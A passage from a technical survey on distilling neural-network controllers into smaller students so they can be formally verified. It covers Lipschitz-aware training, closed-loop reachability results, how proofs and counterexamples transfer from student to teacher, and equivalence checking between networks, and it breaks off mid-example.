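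Training on the states the student itself visits may not be enough for verification. The sets that a closed-loop tool computes include states that no run reaches, and erratic student behaviour there can enlarge the next set and make the proof fail. Sampling the whole state space covers these states but uses some of a small student's capacity on irrelevant ones. A designer could reasonably train on both kinds of data.

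### Balancing imitation against the Lipschitz constant

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, trained students to have a small Lipschitz constant as well as to imitate the teacher. They sampled states at random from the whole state space and used two objectives:

- J_loss, the average of (κ(x) − κ_teacher(x))² over the sampled states
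- J_lip = (L − L_target)²

They computed L by multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices, with an extra factor of 1/4 for each sigmoid layer. The result is an upper bound, so the network's true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller.

At every training step, Fan and colleagues' method chooses a direction using the gradients of the two objectives, g_loss and g_lip. This avoids minimising a weighted sum of the objectives, whose weights they say are hard to tune. If the gradients' dot product is positive, some direction improves both objectives, and the method uses the one that bisects the angle between the gradients. The step length is the average of the two gradients' projections onto that direction.

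If the dot product is negative, the gradients conflict. While the imitation error is above a chosen threshold, the method gives priority to imitation and removes the part of g_loss that would worsen the Lipschitz objective:

g = g_loss − (g_loss·g_lip / ‖g_lip‖²) g_lip

Once the error is below the threshold, the two gradients swap roles, so the method lowers the Lipschitz constant without, to first order, changing the error. With two-dimensional gradients, the three cases look like this:

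| Case | g_loss | g_lip | Combined gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 1) |
| Conflict, large error | (4, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (2.56, 1.92) |
| Conflict, small error | (4, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |

In the second row, the combined gradient is perpendicular to g_lip, so a small step reduces the error and leaves L almost unchanged. In the third row, it is perpendicular to g_loss. The paper's formulas divide by the gradient's length instead of its squared length, which would give (1.8, 0.8) in the third row and make the Lipschitz objective worse. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes a perpendicular projection.

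Without the switch of priority, training would keep reducing an error that is already acceptable. The method also redraws the threshold at random, between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal value, to avoid getting stuck. In practice, the error and the Lipschitz constant fluctuated, and one often rose as the other fell.

### The Dubins car

Fan and colleagues tested the method on a Dubins car, a simple model in which the car moves at constant speed and the controller chooses only how fast it turns. The car starts in a box 0.1 wide in each coordinate, drives along a corridor past a square obstacle, and must be inside a target region at step 40. The teacher had two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and a tanh output. It had been trained on 1.3 million examples of an optimal controller's actions. The distillation queried the teacher at 100,000 states in each iteration and did not use those examples.

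Fan and colleagues trained one student with a Lipschitz target of 100 and another with a target of 0. The second reached 13.1. They also trained a teacher and two students with tanh units for another tool, Verisig, which rewrites each smooth unit as a differential equation. The first row for each tool is the teacher:

| Tool | Lipschitz bound | Verdict | Step reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
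| ReachNN | 244.3 | Unknown | 15 | 13 hours |
| ReachNN | 100.0 | Unknown | 34 | 13,765 s |
| ReachNN | 13.1 | Proved | 40 | 4,657 s |
| Verisig | 348.6 | Unknown | 6 | 15 s |
| Verisig | 150.4 | Unknown | 14 | 12 s |
| Verisig | 17.1 | Unknown | 18 | 12 s |

The trend is clear for both tools, and ReachNN's error formula explains much of it. On the same box of states, a controller with a Lipschitz constant of 244.3 would need about 6,500 times as many sample points as one with a constant of 13.1 to get the same first term in the formula. Simulated runs suggested that all three ReachNN controllers might satisfy the property, so the teacher's "unknown" result is probably due to the computed sets being too loose.

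The successful student turned the car more slowly than the teacher did and passed closer to the obstacle. The error tolerance was 0.05. If this refers to the mean squared error, as the definition of J_loss implies, the student's steering could typically differ from the teacher's by as much as 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1. This difference matters less than it would if the student were only a stand-in for verifying the teacher, because Fan and colleagues intended the student to replace the teacher in the car.

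### Does a small Lipschitz constant help an exact verifier?

The car study doesn't answer this, because ReachNN and Verisig both over-approximate. The students also had the same architecture as their teachers, including the tanh output, so they were neither smaller nor pure ReLU networks.

An earlier example in the same paper comes closer. Fan and colleagues trained separate networks with different Lipschitz constants to imitate the same optimal controller for a system with two state variables. ReachNN proved the property in 1,063 seconds at a Lipschitz constant of 9.34 but returned "unknown" at 100 and 390, and Verisig never proved it. A third tool, Sherlock, proved the property for pure ReLU networks with Lipschitz constants of 8.3, 50.0 and 93.6, taking 6.0 seconds each time.

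Like ReachNN, Sherlock replaces the controller with a polynomial. But it finds the polynomial's largest error by solving a MILP over the actual ReLU network, so it doesn't need the Lipschitz constant to cover gaps between samples. Sherlock was the only one of the three tools that used a MILP, and it gained nothing measurable from a smaller Lipschitz constant. However, the range of constants was narrower than for the other tools, and the closed-loop result is still an over-approximation.

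A network's Lipschitz bound can fall without reducing the number of unstable neurons. If a designer divides the output layer's weights by ten, the bound falls tenfold, but the inputs to the hidden ReLUs over a given region stay the same, so the MILP needs exactly as many binary variables as before. A smaller Lipschitz constant may still help indirectly, for instance if it keeps the reachable sets smaller and so leaves fewer neurons unstable at later steps. But a designer who plans to use an exact verifier should penalise unstable neurons directly and treat the Lipschitz constant as a secondary aim.

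A tool can also treat only some neurons exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) ranks the ReLUs across all layers by the area of the triangle that would over-approximate each one, then encodes those with the largest areas exactly and relaxes the rest. For bounds l and u of opposite sign, the area is |l|·u/2, which gives 0.5 for a neuron ranging from −1 to 1 and 0.1 for one ranging from −0.2 to 1. The stability penalty −tanh(1 + u·l) depends on the same product, so a student trained with it should suit this method well.

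### Several teachers, one student

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cocktail*, distilled a combination of controllers into one network. They first used reinforcement learning to choose a weight for each controller in each state, with a reward that penalised unsafe states and the use of energy. The weighted sum of the controllers' actions controlled the system well, but no current tool could verify it. They then trained a student to match it by minimising

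max over ‖δ‖ ≤ Δ of (κ(s + δ) − u)² + λ‖q‖²

Here s is a state, u is the combined controller's action in that state, δ is a small disturbance and q contains the student's weights. The method approximates the worst δ with one gradient step and uses it in only some training steps, chosen at random. Because u stays fixed while the state changes, the loss, like the imitation term in AD-CERT, favours a student whose output changes less with the state.

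For three simulated systems, the table compares this student with one trained by plain distillation. "Safe runs" is the share of 500 random starting states from which the system stayed safe while an attacker disturbed the controller's readings.

| System | Lipschitz bound: plain, robust | Safe runs: plain, robust |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 20.5, 7.6 | 95.2%, 98.8% |
| Three-variable system | 12.1, 7.1 | 91.6%, 98.2% |
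| Pole balanced on a cart | 126.1, 72.5 | 92.2%, 96.0% |

For the oscillator, Wang and colleagues computed an invariant set, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. This took about 32 minutes for the robust student and around 11 hours for the plain one. For the three-variable system, the tool proved the robust student safe for 15 steps within minutes, but crashed on the plain student after 12 steps. They did not formally verify the cart, and the safety percentages come from simulation.

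These verification times again come from a method that replaces the network with polynomials, so they have the same limitation as Fan and colleagues' results. Both students were also slightly safer than the combined controller on the undisturbed oscillator, which would be a drawback if either were used as a stand-in for that controller.

### Decision trees as students

A decision tree is easier to verify than a neural network because it contains no activation functions. Each internal node compares one state variable with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. Each leaf therefore covers a box of states that share one action, and the verifier only has to follow the system's motion from that box.

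Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, trains such a tree in a DAgger-like loop. Plain DAgger treats all disagreements alike, but VIPER samples each state in proportion to how much a bad action could lose there:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the teacher's expected future reward from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the first action is a. Suppose a car can turn left or right. The two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9.9 on an open road, and 10 and 0 beside a wall. If the teacher always chooses the better action, the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the state beside the wall appears a hundred times as often in training. The tree can then use its few nodes for states where a mistake loses a lot of reward. If the teacher provides action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses their logarithms instead.

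*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are significantly smaller than DAgger's, but still larger than necessary for their performance. VIPER also works only with discrete actions, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so it can imitate a controller that outputs a continuous steering angle only if the angle is rounded first.

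*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) gets a similar benefit by dividing a controller's input space into finitely many cells and assigning one action to each. It cites evidence that even coarse cells often reduce performance only slightly on standard control tasks. When a closed-loop proof fails, the paper's method, ReachECO, uses the failed analysis to derive constraints for repairing the controller.

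A ReLU controller that chooses among discrete actions can be converted into a decision tree without loss. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) build the tree by splitting the state space wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The network is linear within each part, so further splits can separate the areas where different actions have the highest score. The algorithm uses linear programs to skip any branch that no state can reach.

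Their small example has one hidden neuron, z = max(0, x₁), and three output scores of 0.001, 0 and z. The network chooses action 1 if x₁ is at most 0.001 and action 3 otherwise. An SMT encoding of the network needs the extra variable z and several clauses to define it, while an encoding of the tree only has to compare x₁ with 0.001.

Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action in every state, so the network can remain deployed while the verifier analyzes the tree. The number of nodes in the tree grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, but the exponent increases with the number of inputs and layers. Converting each of their test networks took less than a minute. The trees made step-by-step verification up to 21 times faster for a car climbing a hill (two state variables) and up to twice as fast for a pole balanced on a cart (four).

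Exact verification over many steps remained hard even with trees. Chang and colleagues encoded all steps of the hill-climbing task at once for a network with a single hidden neuron and for its tree, which had three leaves. Verification exceeded the limit of 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps for the network and beyond 64 for the tree. On the pole-balancing task, it exceeded the limit beyond 10 steps for every controller.

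A designer could distil a smooth teacher into a ReLU student and then convert the student into a tree. Only the conversion would be exact, so the tree would differ from the teacher wherever the student does.

### Closed-loop tools in 2025 and 2026

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report results from five tools on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, but there are still some problems that no tool can solve. Many of the controllers were themselves trained by imitation. The one for a simple car, for example, learned from a controller that plans ahead by optimisation.

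Two of the benchmarks bear on student design. In a navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. One controller had ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other had training on whole sets of states, which makes it more robust. Both have two layers of 64 ReLUs and a tanh output. The other benchmark, a cart on a spring, includes one controller with ReLUs and one with sigmoid units. The table gives times in seconds for the four tools that used the standard version of the problems:

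| Tool | Robot, ordinary training | Robot, robust training | Cart, ReLU | Cart, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 129 | 21 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 5.2 | 232 | 0.5 |
| NNV | Not proved | 405 | 25 | 118 |

The robot results are good evidence that training can make a controller much easier to verify without changing its architecture, because the results from all four tools agree. The gap persisted in the following year's *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), where CORA took 412 seconds for one controller and 2.3 seconds for the other. However, neither controller was a distilled student, and each kind of training produced only one network.

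The cart results suggest that replacing smooth units with ReLUs is not always worthwhile in a closed loop. All four tools accept sigmoid units directly, and two were faster on the sigmoid controller. JuliaReach had to split the starting states into 240 boxes to control its error on the ReLU controller, but needed no splitting for the sigmoid one. The comparison is rough, because the ReLU controller had to stay within bounds for 20 seconds while the sigmoid one had to reach a target within 5. Still, a designer with a small smooth controller should probably try one of these tools on it before distilling it.

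The number of control steps can be a bigger obstacle than the network. In one benchmark, a controller balances a pole by acting every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA proved the property only after shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original width.

There seems to be little recent work on distilling one neural controller into another for verification. In the closely related *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025), a network imitates a controller that chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem. The method computes a box containing every state that the system can reach under the network's control. To cover the system under the original controller too, it enlarges the box by a ball whose radius bounds how far the two systems' paths can diverge.

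## What a proof about the student establishes

A proof about the student covers one function on one input region. What it is worth for a real system depends on which network the system runs and on what anyone has proved about the difference between the two networks:

- If the system runs the student, the proof applies to it directly, and the teacher matters only as a source of good performance.
- If the system runs the teacher and someone has proved a discrepancy bound (a number ε such that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε everywhere in the region), some properties carry over to the teacher.
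- If the system runs the teacher and nobody has proved such a bound, nothing about the teacher follows, however closely the two networks agree in tests.

### Deploying the student

Shriver and colleagues meant the student to replace the teacher, as did Fan and colleagues. Fan and colleagues point out that the student is the controller in the system they verify, so their method works as long as the tool can prove that this system meets its specification. They don't need to bound how much the student differs from the teacher, because the proof about the student would hold even if the teacher crashed the car.

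The student's error relative to the teacher still matters for performance, because the verified properties cover only a small part of what makes a controller good. A steering network that satisfies all ten R4V properties may still drive badly. Even if a manufacturer has driven the teacher for a million kilometres, the student needs its own road tests because it computes a different function.

The main reason to keep the teacher in service is to avoid losing performance. Chang and colleagues write that distilled models typically perform worse in operation than the original. They also write that finding good measures of how well a distilled model approximates its original is an open problem.

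### Running the teacher without a bound

Suppose a student provably never steers by more than 10 degrees, and the teacher's output is within 0.01 degrees of the student's at a million test inputs. A second teacher could have the same outputs as the first at all of those inputs and still steer by 40 degrees between two of them, in a narrow spike like the one described earlier. The proof and the test results would be the same for both teachers, so they cannot establish that the one in use is safe.

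If the test inputs are a random sample of the conditions of use, close agreement is still evidence that large disagreements are infrequent. But this evidence is statistical, and it is weakest for rare inputs, which are the main reason for using an exact verifier. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) likewise rule out compression techniques such as pruning and quantisation for formal verification because these techniques lack formal error bounds.

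### Transferring a proof with a bound

Let tᵢ(x) and sᵢ(x) be the i-th outputs of the teacher and the student, and suppose that

|tᵢ(x) − sᵢ(x)| ≤ ε for every output i and every x in the region X.

The first kind of property requires the outputs to stay in a safe set Y. Shrinking Y by ε leaves the points y for which Y contains every point within ε of y in each coordinate. If all the student's outputs lie in this shrunken set, all the teacher's outputs lie in Y, because t(x) is within ε of s(x) in each coordinate. For example, if the steering angle must stay within 10 degrees of zero and ε is 1.5 degrees, the verifier has to prove that the student's angle stays within 8.5 degrees of zero.

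For a classifier, suppose that the student's score for class c exceeds its score for every other class j by more than 2ε throughout X. At worst, the teacher's score for c is lower than the student's by ε and its score for j is higher by ε, so

t_c(x) − t_j(x) ≥ (s_c(x) − ε) − (s_j(x) + ε) = s_c(x) − s_j(x) − 2ε > 0

and the teacher also chooses c.

Suppose the student's smallest margin in the region is 0.30. With ε = 0.10, the teacher's margin is at least 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the property transfers. With ε = 0.16, the lower bound is 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02, so the proof about the student doesn't establish whether the property holds for the teacher. If the student's two scores are 0.60 and 0.30, for example, the teacher's could be 0.44 and 0.46, which reverses the decision, or they could equal the student's.

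The two rules subtract different amounts because a margin involves two outputs. In general, for a linear inequality a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ ≤ b, the verifier has to prove the property for the student with b reduced by ε(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|). The reduction is ε for a limit on one output and 2ε for a margin.

Dividing the region can make a failed transfer succeed. In the example with ε = 0.16, the networks may differ most at a point far from where the margin is smallest. Suppose one half of the region has ε = 0.16 and a smallest margin of 0.50, while the other has ε = 0.08 and a smallest margin of 0.30. Both halves then pass because each margin exceeds 2ε, which is 0.32 in the first half and 0.16 in the second.

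Bounding each output separately can also require a larger student margin than necessary. If the teacher's scores equal the student's plus 5 for every class, ε is 5, although the two networks have identical margins and always choose the same class. Bounding the difference between the two networks' margins directly by η avoids this, since the student's margin then only has to exceed η.

All of this assumes that the bound ε holds with certainty. If it holds only with a stated confidence, as in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022), then the conclusion about the original network also holds only with that confidence.

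### Counterexamples

A counterexample for the student is only a candidate counterexample for the teacher. The remedy is to run the teacher on the same input, which takes a fraction of a second and requires no value of ε. If the teacher misbehaves there too, the fault is real. With ε = 0.10, the possibilities at a single input are:

| Student's margin | Range of the teacher's margin | Conclusion |
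|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | Teacher is correct |
| 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | Run the teacher |
| −0.15 | −0.35 to 0.05 | Run the teacher |
| −0.25 | −0.45 to −0.05 | Teacher is also wrong |

If ε is a valid bound and the student violates the property by more than 2ε in the margin, or by more than ε in a single output, the teacher also violates the property at that input. Running the teacher there is a quick way to confirm this, so the guarantee is most useful as a check on ε. For example, if ε is claimed to be 0.10 and the student's margin is −0.25, but the teacher behaves correctly at the same input, the claimed bound is false.

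If the teacher behaves correctly at the student's counterexample, the property is still undecided for the teacher, because it may fail elsewhere in the region. The designer can start an adversarial search on the teacher from that input, or add the input to the training data and distil again.

Exact verification of the student can still leave the teacher's correctness undecided. This happens when the student's smallest margin lies between −2ε and 2ε and the teacher behaves correctly at every input tried. Spending more time verifying the same student does not help. The designer needs a smaller ε, which usually means a better student, smaller regions or a tighter calculation of the bound.

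### How differences grow in a closed loop

In a closed loop, even a small difference in one action changes the next state, so the two systems then act from different states. The growth of this difference depends on the following quantities:

- f(x, u) is the next state when the system is in state x and the controller takes action u.
- T and S are the teacher and the student, and x_T and x_S are the states of their two loops at the same step.
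- e is a bound on the distance between x_T and x_S, and e′ is the bound one step later.
- L_x limits how much the next state changes per unit change of state, with the action fixed.
- L_u limits how much the next state changes per unit change of action, with the state fixed.
- L_S is the student's Lipschitz constant.
- ε is a bound on the size of T(x) − S(x).

The definitions of L_x and L_u give

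e′ ≤ L_x·e + L_u·‖T(x_T) − S(x_S)‖

The two actions differ partly because the networks differ and partly because the states do. Comparing both with S(x_T), the action the student would take in the teacher's state, separates the two causes:

‖T(x_T) − S(x_S)‖ ≤ ‖T(x_T) − S(x_T)‖ + ‖S(x_T) − S(x_S)‖ ≤ ε + L_S·e

Substituting this into the first inequality gives

e′ ≤ (L_x + L_u·L_S)·e + L_u·ε

Suppose the bracket is 1.1, L_u = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, and both loops start in the same state. The first step allows a difference of 0.005. Each later step multiplies the existing difference by 1.1 and adds another 0.005, so after n steps the bound is 0.05 × (1.1ⁿ − 1). After 20 steps it is about 0.29. The bracket determines how fast the bound grows:

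| Bracket | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 2.2 |

If the student provably stays at least 0.40 from an obstacle for 20 steps, the teacher stays at least 0.11 from it in the row where the bracket is 1.1. Over 40 steps, the bound is useless for the same bracket.

The recurrence can give a very loose bound. In the system from the Lipschitz example, the next state is x + 0.1u. If the student outputs −x, then L_x = 1, L_u = 0.1 and L_S = 1, so the bracket is 1.1. But the student's action counteracts any difference in state, so each step multiplies that difference by 0.9. If we bound the student's whole loop, x → f(x, S(x)), instead of its parts, 0.9 replaces the bracket and the bound after 20 steps falls from 0.29 to 0.04.

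The bound ε must hold on every state the teacher can visit, because the derivation compares the networks at the teacher's state x_T. A verifier that computes the student's reachable sets covers only the states the student can visit. The designer can cover the teacher's states one step at a time. If the teacher's state is within e of the student's reachable set, the designer need only prove the bound on that set enlarged by e. The recurrence then gives the enlargement for the next step.

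Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid the Lipschitz constants by enlarging the set of actions instead. At each control step, their algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the set of actions the student can take from the current set of states.
2. Enlarge this set by the largest difference between the two networks.
3. Compute every state the system can reach under any of these actions, and repeat from there.

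If the bound holds on every input set that arises, the enlarged set contains every action the teacher could take, so the computed states include all of the teacher's. The published algorithm never checks that the bound holds. It also mistakenly enlarges the actions by only half the largest difference. If the student always outputs 0 and the teacher always outputs 1, the largest difference is 1, and a ball of radius 0.5 around 0 doesn't contain the teacher's action. The method is sound if the radius is the full difference.

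Xiang and Shao tested the algorithm on a car that follows another car as it brakes. The teacher had five layers of 20 ReLUs and the student had two layers of five, and their outputs differed by up to 1.0234. Computing the reachable sets for 300 control steps took 12.4 seconds with the teacher and 1.1 seconds with the student. The published sets use the halved radius, so they do not establish safety for the teacher, and the correct sets would be larger. Correcting the radius should preserve most of the speedup, because enlarging a set by a bigger ball takes little extra computation.

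### Verifying a stand-in and running the original

Two other approaches also keep the original network in use, but they calculate the substitute from it instead of training one, so the construction provides the guarantee.

Ladner and Althoff merge neurons whose outputs barely vary over the input region. Suppose three sigmoid neurons always output between 0.98 and 1 and feed the next neuron with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3. Together they contribute between 0.584 and 0.604. The method deletes all three and adds this interval to the next neuron's bias. The reduced network therefore produces a set of outputs that contains the original's output, and if that set avoids the unsafe outputs, so does the original. The original can be safe even if that set includes unsafe outputs, so when a proof fails, the method tries again with more neurons and eventually with the original network.

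In a digit classifier with six layers of 200 sigmoid units, merging neurons with a tolerance of 0.005 left 42% of them for pixel changes of up to 0.005. Verification still succeeded on every image for which it had succeeded with the original network. A tolerance of 0.1 left 24% of the neurons, but verification succeeded on only 69% of those images. A reduced network built for one input region also works for any part of that region, but other regions generally need a new one.

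The exact conversion to a decision tree by Chang and colleagues, described earlier, goes further and makes the discrepancy zero.

Neither approach can replace a ReLU student distilled from a smooth teacher. The units left in Ladner and Althoff's reduced network are still sigmoid or tanh, so a verifier limited to ReLUs cannot encode it exactly. Chang and colleagues' conversion requires a ReLU network with discrete actions. A designer who wants to run a smooth teacher and verify a ReLU student still has to prove the bound ε separately.

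Deploying the student is simpler if it performs well enough, because no margin is lost to ε. The argument for keeping the teacher is strongest when the student performs much worse, but such a student probably also differs more from the teacher, so ε is larger and fewer properties transfer.

### From the proof to the deployed system

Even if the system runs the student, the proof does not cover input preprocessing, rounding in the student's arithmetic, bugs in the verifier, the accuracy of the environment model, or the choice of property.

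Preprocessing matters most when the student's input differs in size from the teacher's. Shriver and colleagues used 10 × 10 images for the drone network, in which each pixel stands for a block of 400 original pixels. If the resizing averages each block, changing every camera pixel by up to 2 changes each average by at most 2. Their properties allow changes of that size, so the proof covers them. Some resizing methods use negative weights, which can amplify the change beyond what the proof covers.

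If the teacher remains deployed, the comparison must include the resizing as part of the student. The student gives the same output for any two camera images that are resized to the same small image, so if the teacher's outputs on two such images differ by D, then ε is at least D/2, however well the student is trained.

The transfer rules can also account for rounding. If each output of the deployed student differs from the ideal student's by at most r, both predict the same class wherever the ideal student's margin exceeds 2r. For a deployed teacher, the student's margin has to exceed 2(ε + r), where r now bounds the teacher's rounding error. It is difficult to find an r that holds on the actual hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested wrongly certified some of them. A student is unlikely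 to contain such a mechanism by accident, but the result matters if the network comes from an untrusted source.

Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the hardware and software, such as a fixed order of operations. *TAO* (2025) notes that making computations reproducible in this way significantly reduces performance and takes substantial engineering work. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which avoid floating point, but if a designer quantises a student after verifying it, the result is a new function that also needs to be verified. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

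A verifier's false proofs are harder to notice than its false counterexamples, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. In the 2023 verification competition, the Marabou team reported proofs for every problem in one benchmark, and the organisers later found the result unsound because of issues with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such errors with networks trained to fail at a few chosen inputs and to be robust almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks rarely find the failures. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of this benchmark in which every problem has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. A designer can reduce the risk by checking important proofs with a second verifier that shares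 little code with the first.

A closed-loop proof also depends on the model of the environment. Fan and colleagues' proof for the car assumes constant speed and exact steering, so it does not cover a slippery road, a faulty position sensor or a start just outside the small starting box. The designer can cover some of these cases by letting the model's speed or friction vary over a range, but this enlarges the reachable sets and makes the proof harder.

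Finally, the property may not capture what the designer cares about. The ten steering properties in the R4V study are based on ten of 15,837 test images. Rain, glare or a tilted camera changes many pixels by far more than the properties allow, so a network can satisfy all ten and still steer off the road in bad weather.

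## Proving a bound on the difference between teacher and student

Transferring a property from the student to the teacher requires a proved bound ε on the difference between their outputs across the region. A verifier can prove this bound, but most verifiers analyse one network at a time, so the usual first step is to combine the two networks into one.

### The joint network

Xiang and Shao build a network that runs teacher and student on the same input and outputs the difference between their outputs. They assemble it as follows:

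- The first layer stacks the teacher's weights on top of the student's, so both networks read the same input.
- Each later layer holds the two weight matrices in separate blocks, with zeros elsewhere, so neither network affects the other.
- If the student has fewer layers, extra layers copy its last hidden values forward unchanged.
- A final layer subtracts the student's outputs from the teacher's.

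The largest absolute output of this joint network is the largest difference between teacher and student, so any tool that can bound the network's output can provide ε. If the student's hidden units are ReLUs, the copying layers can use ReLUs too, because the values they copy are never negative. These extra ReLUs are stable, so they need no binary variables.

For example, let the teacher be the two-neuron network from the first section, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), with x between −1 and 2. Let the student be 0.5·max(0, x). The joint network computes

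max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) − 0.5·max(0, x)

The difference between the two networks is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2, so the largest difference is 0.5. Comparing only their output ranges gives a looser bound of 1, because both networks output values from 0 to 1.

Xiang and Shao got the bound of 1.0234 by applying this to the cruise controller described earlier. The controlled car starts 83 to 86 metres behind another car, and both move at about 30 metres per second. The car in front brakes, and the controller acts every 0.01 seconds for 3 seconds. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the starting speed.

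The reported speedup, from 12.4 to 1.1 seconds, doesn't include the time spent computing the bound. Xiang and Shao describe that computation as a one-time offline step and don't report how long it took. If it took more than 11.3 seconds, verifying the teacher directly would have been faster for this one property.

The halved radius in their algorithm, described earlier, comes from a proposition about output sets that contains the same error. A radius of half the bound would be enough if the set were centered on the average of the two networks' outputs, which may explain the mistake.

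The paper doesn't state which radius the cruise-control experiment used, but the verdict probably doesn't depend on it. If the experiment used the halved radius, the analysis left out up to 0.51 metres per second squared of acceleration. Over 3 seconds, that could move the car by about 2.3 metres and raise the required gap by about 2.1 metres, ignoring any further effect through the controller. The gap starts about 31 metres above the requirement, which is much more than these changes combined.

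### ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence

Two networks f₁ and f₂ are ε-equivalent on a region X if ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X. If the norm measures the largest absolute difference in any single output, this is the discrepancy bound from the previous section, except that the inequality here is strict. Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent on X if they give the highest score to the same class at every x in X.

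Neither property, close scores or the same chosen class, implies the other. If the teacher gives two classes scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and the student gives them 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the networks choose different classes. If the student's scores are always ten times the teacher's, the networks always choose the same class, although their scores may be far apart.

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that deciding ε-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025) proved the same for top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. In the worst case, proving either kind of equivalence is therefore about as hard as verifying a single ReLU network. However, the search must handle all the teacher's unstable neurons as well as the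 student's.

An equivalence query takes a fixed ε and returns yes or no. To find a small valid ε, a designer can repeat the query with different values, halving the range of candidates each time. Ten queries narrow a range of width 1 to about 0.001.

### Exact methods for two ReLU networks

The MILPEquiv method (Kleine Büning et al., 2020) encodes both networks in one MILP, with the usual ReLU constraints for each network and shared input variables. To bound the difference in output i, the solver maximises tᵢ(x) − sᵢ(x) and then sᵢ(x) − tᵢ(x). The larger maximum is the exact bound for that output.

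For top-1 equivalence, the solver takes each pair of classes k and j, requires the teacher to score k at least as high as every other class, and maximises the student's score difference s_j(x) − s_k(x). If the maximum is negative for every pair, the student always chooses the teacher's class. The two networks can have different architectures, which suits distillation. Teuber and colleagues (2021) report that MILPEquiv worked well on small cases, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64 input pixels and 84 ReLUs in total.

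Tran and colleagues had devised an alternative, geometric path enumeration, for single networks, and the 2021 paper extended it to pairs. The method pushes a whole set of inputs through the teacher and splits the set in two whenever a ReLU's input can take either sign on it. The teacher is linear on each piece this produces. The method then sends each piece of the input region through the student, splitting it further if necessary. Both networks are linear on the resulting pieces, so a linear program can find the largest difference between them on each piece.

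In the small example, the teacher's ReLUs split the region at 0 and 1, and the student's ReLU adds no further split. The difference is 0 on the first piece, x/2 on the second and 1 − x/2 on the third, so its maximum is 0.5.

The number of pieces can double at every unstable ReLU, so the tool, NNEquiv, first tries an over-approximation and splits only where that fails. This and other improvements cut its total time on nine benchmarks from 54,390 to 1,553 seconds.

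Several of these benchmarks compare a ReLU teacher with a separately trained ReLU student, so they are closer to distillation than most tests of equivalence. The table shows six of the nine:

| Networks compared | Property | MILPEquiv | NNEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft network A and a smaller student | ε = 0.05 | Over 3 hours | 85 s |
| Aircraft network B and a smaller student | ε = 0.05 | 320 s | 109 s |
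| Aircraft network A and a retrained network of the same size | ε = 0.05 | Over 3 hours | 167 s |
| Digits, large networks | ε = 15 | 20 s | 36 s |
| Digits, large networks | Top-1 | 26 s | 13 s |
| Digits, larger networks | Top-1 | 386 s | 707 s |

NNEquiv did better on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, while the digit results were mixed. The experiments show that an exact tool can prove a bound for a distilled student, but the conditions were favourable. Teuber and colleagues trained the pairs to be likely to agree on part of the input space and chose the size of each region to suit the test. The bound for the digit networks, ε = 15, is also very loose, because it guarantees that the teacher shares the student's classification only if the student's margin exceeds 30.

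NNEquiv was much better than MILPEquiv at finding disagreements. In 900 regions known to contain one, NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 within two minutes each, compared with 305 for MILPEquiv. Each counterexample is a useful addition to the student's training data.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

If the student is a slightly altered copy of the teacher, a verifier can use the similarity of their weights. Paulsen and colleagues introduced this approach, called differential verification, in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff, which bounds the difference between matching neurons at every layer, not only at the output.

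Suppose the two networks have these first neurons, with x between −1 and 1:

- Teacher: max(0, 2x + 0.1), which ranges from 0 to 2.1
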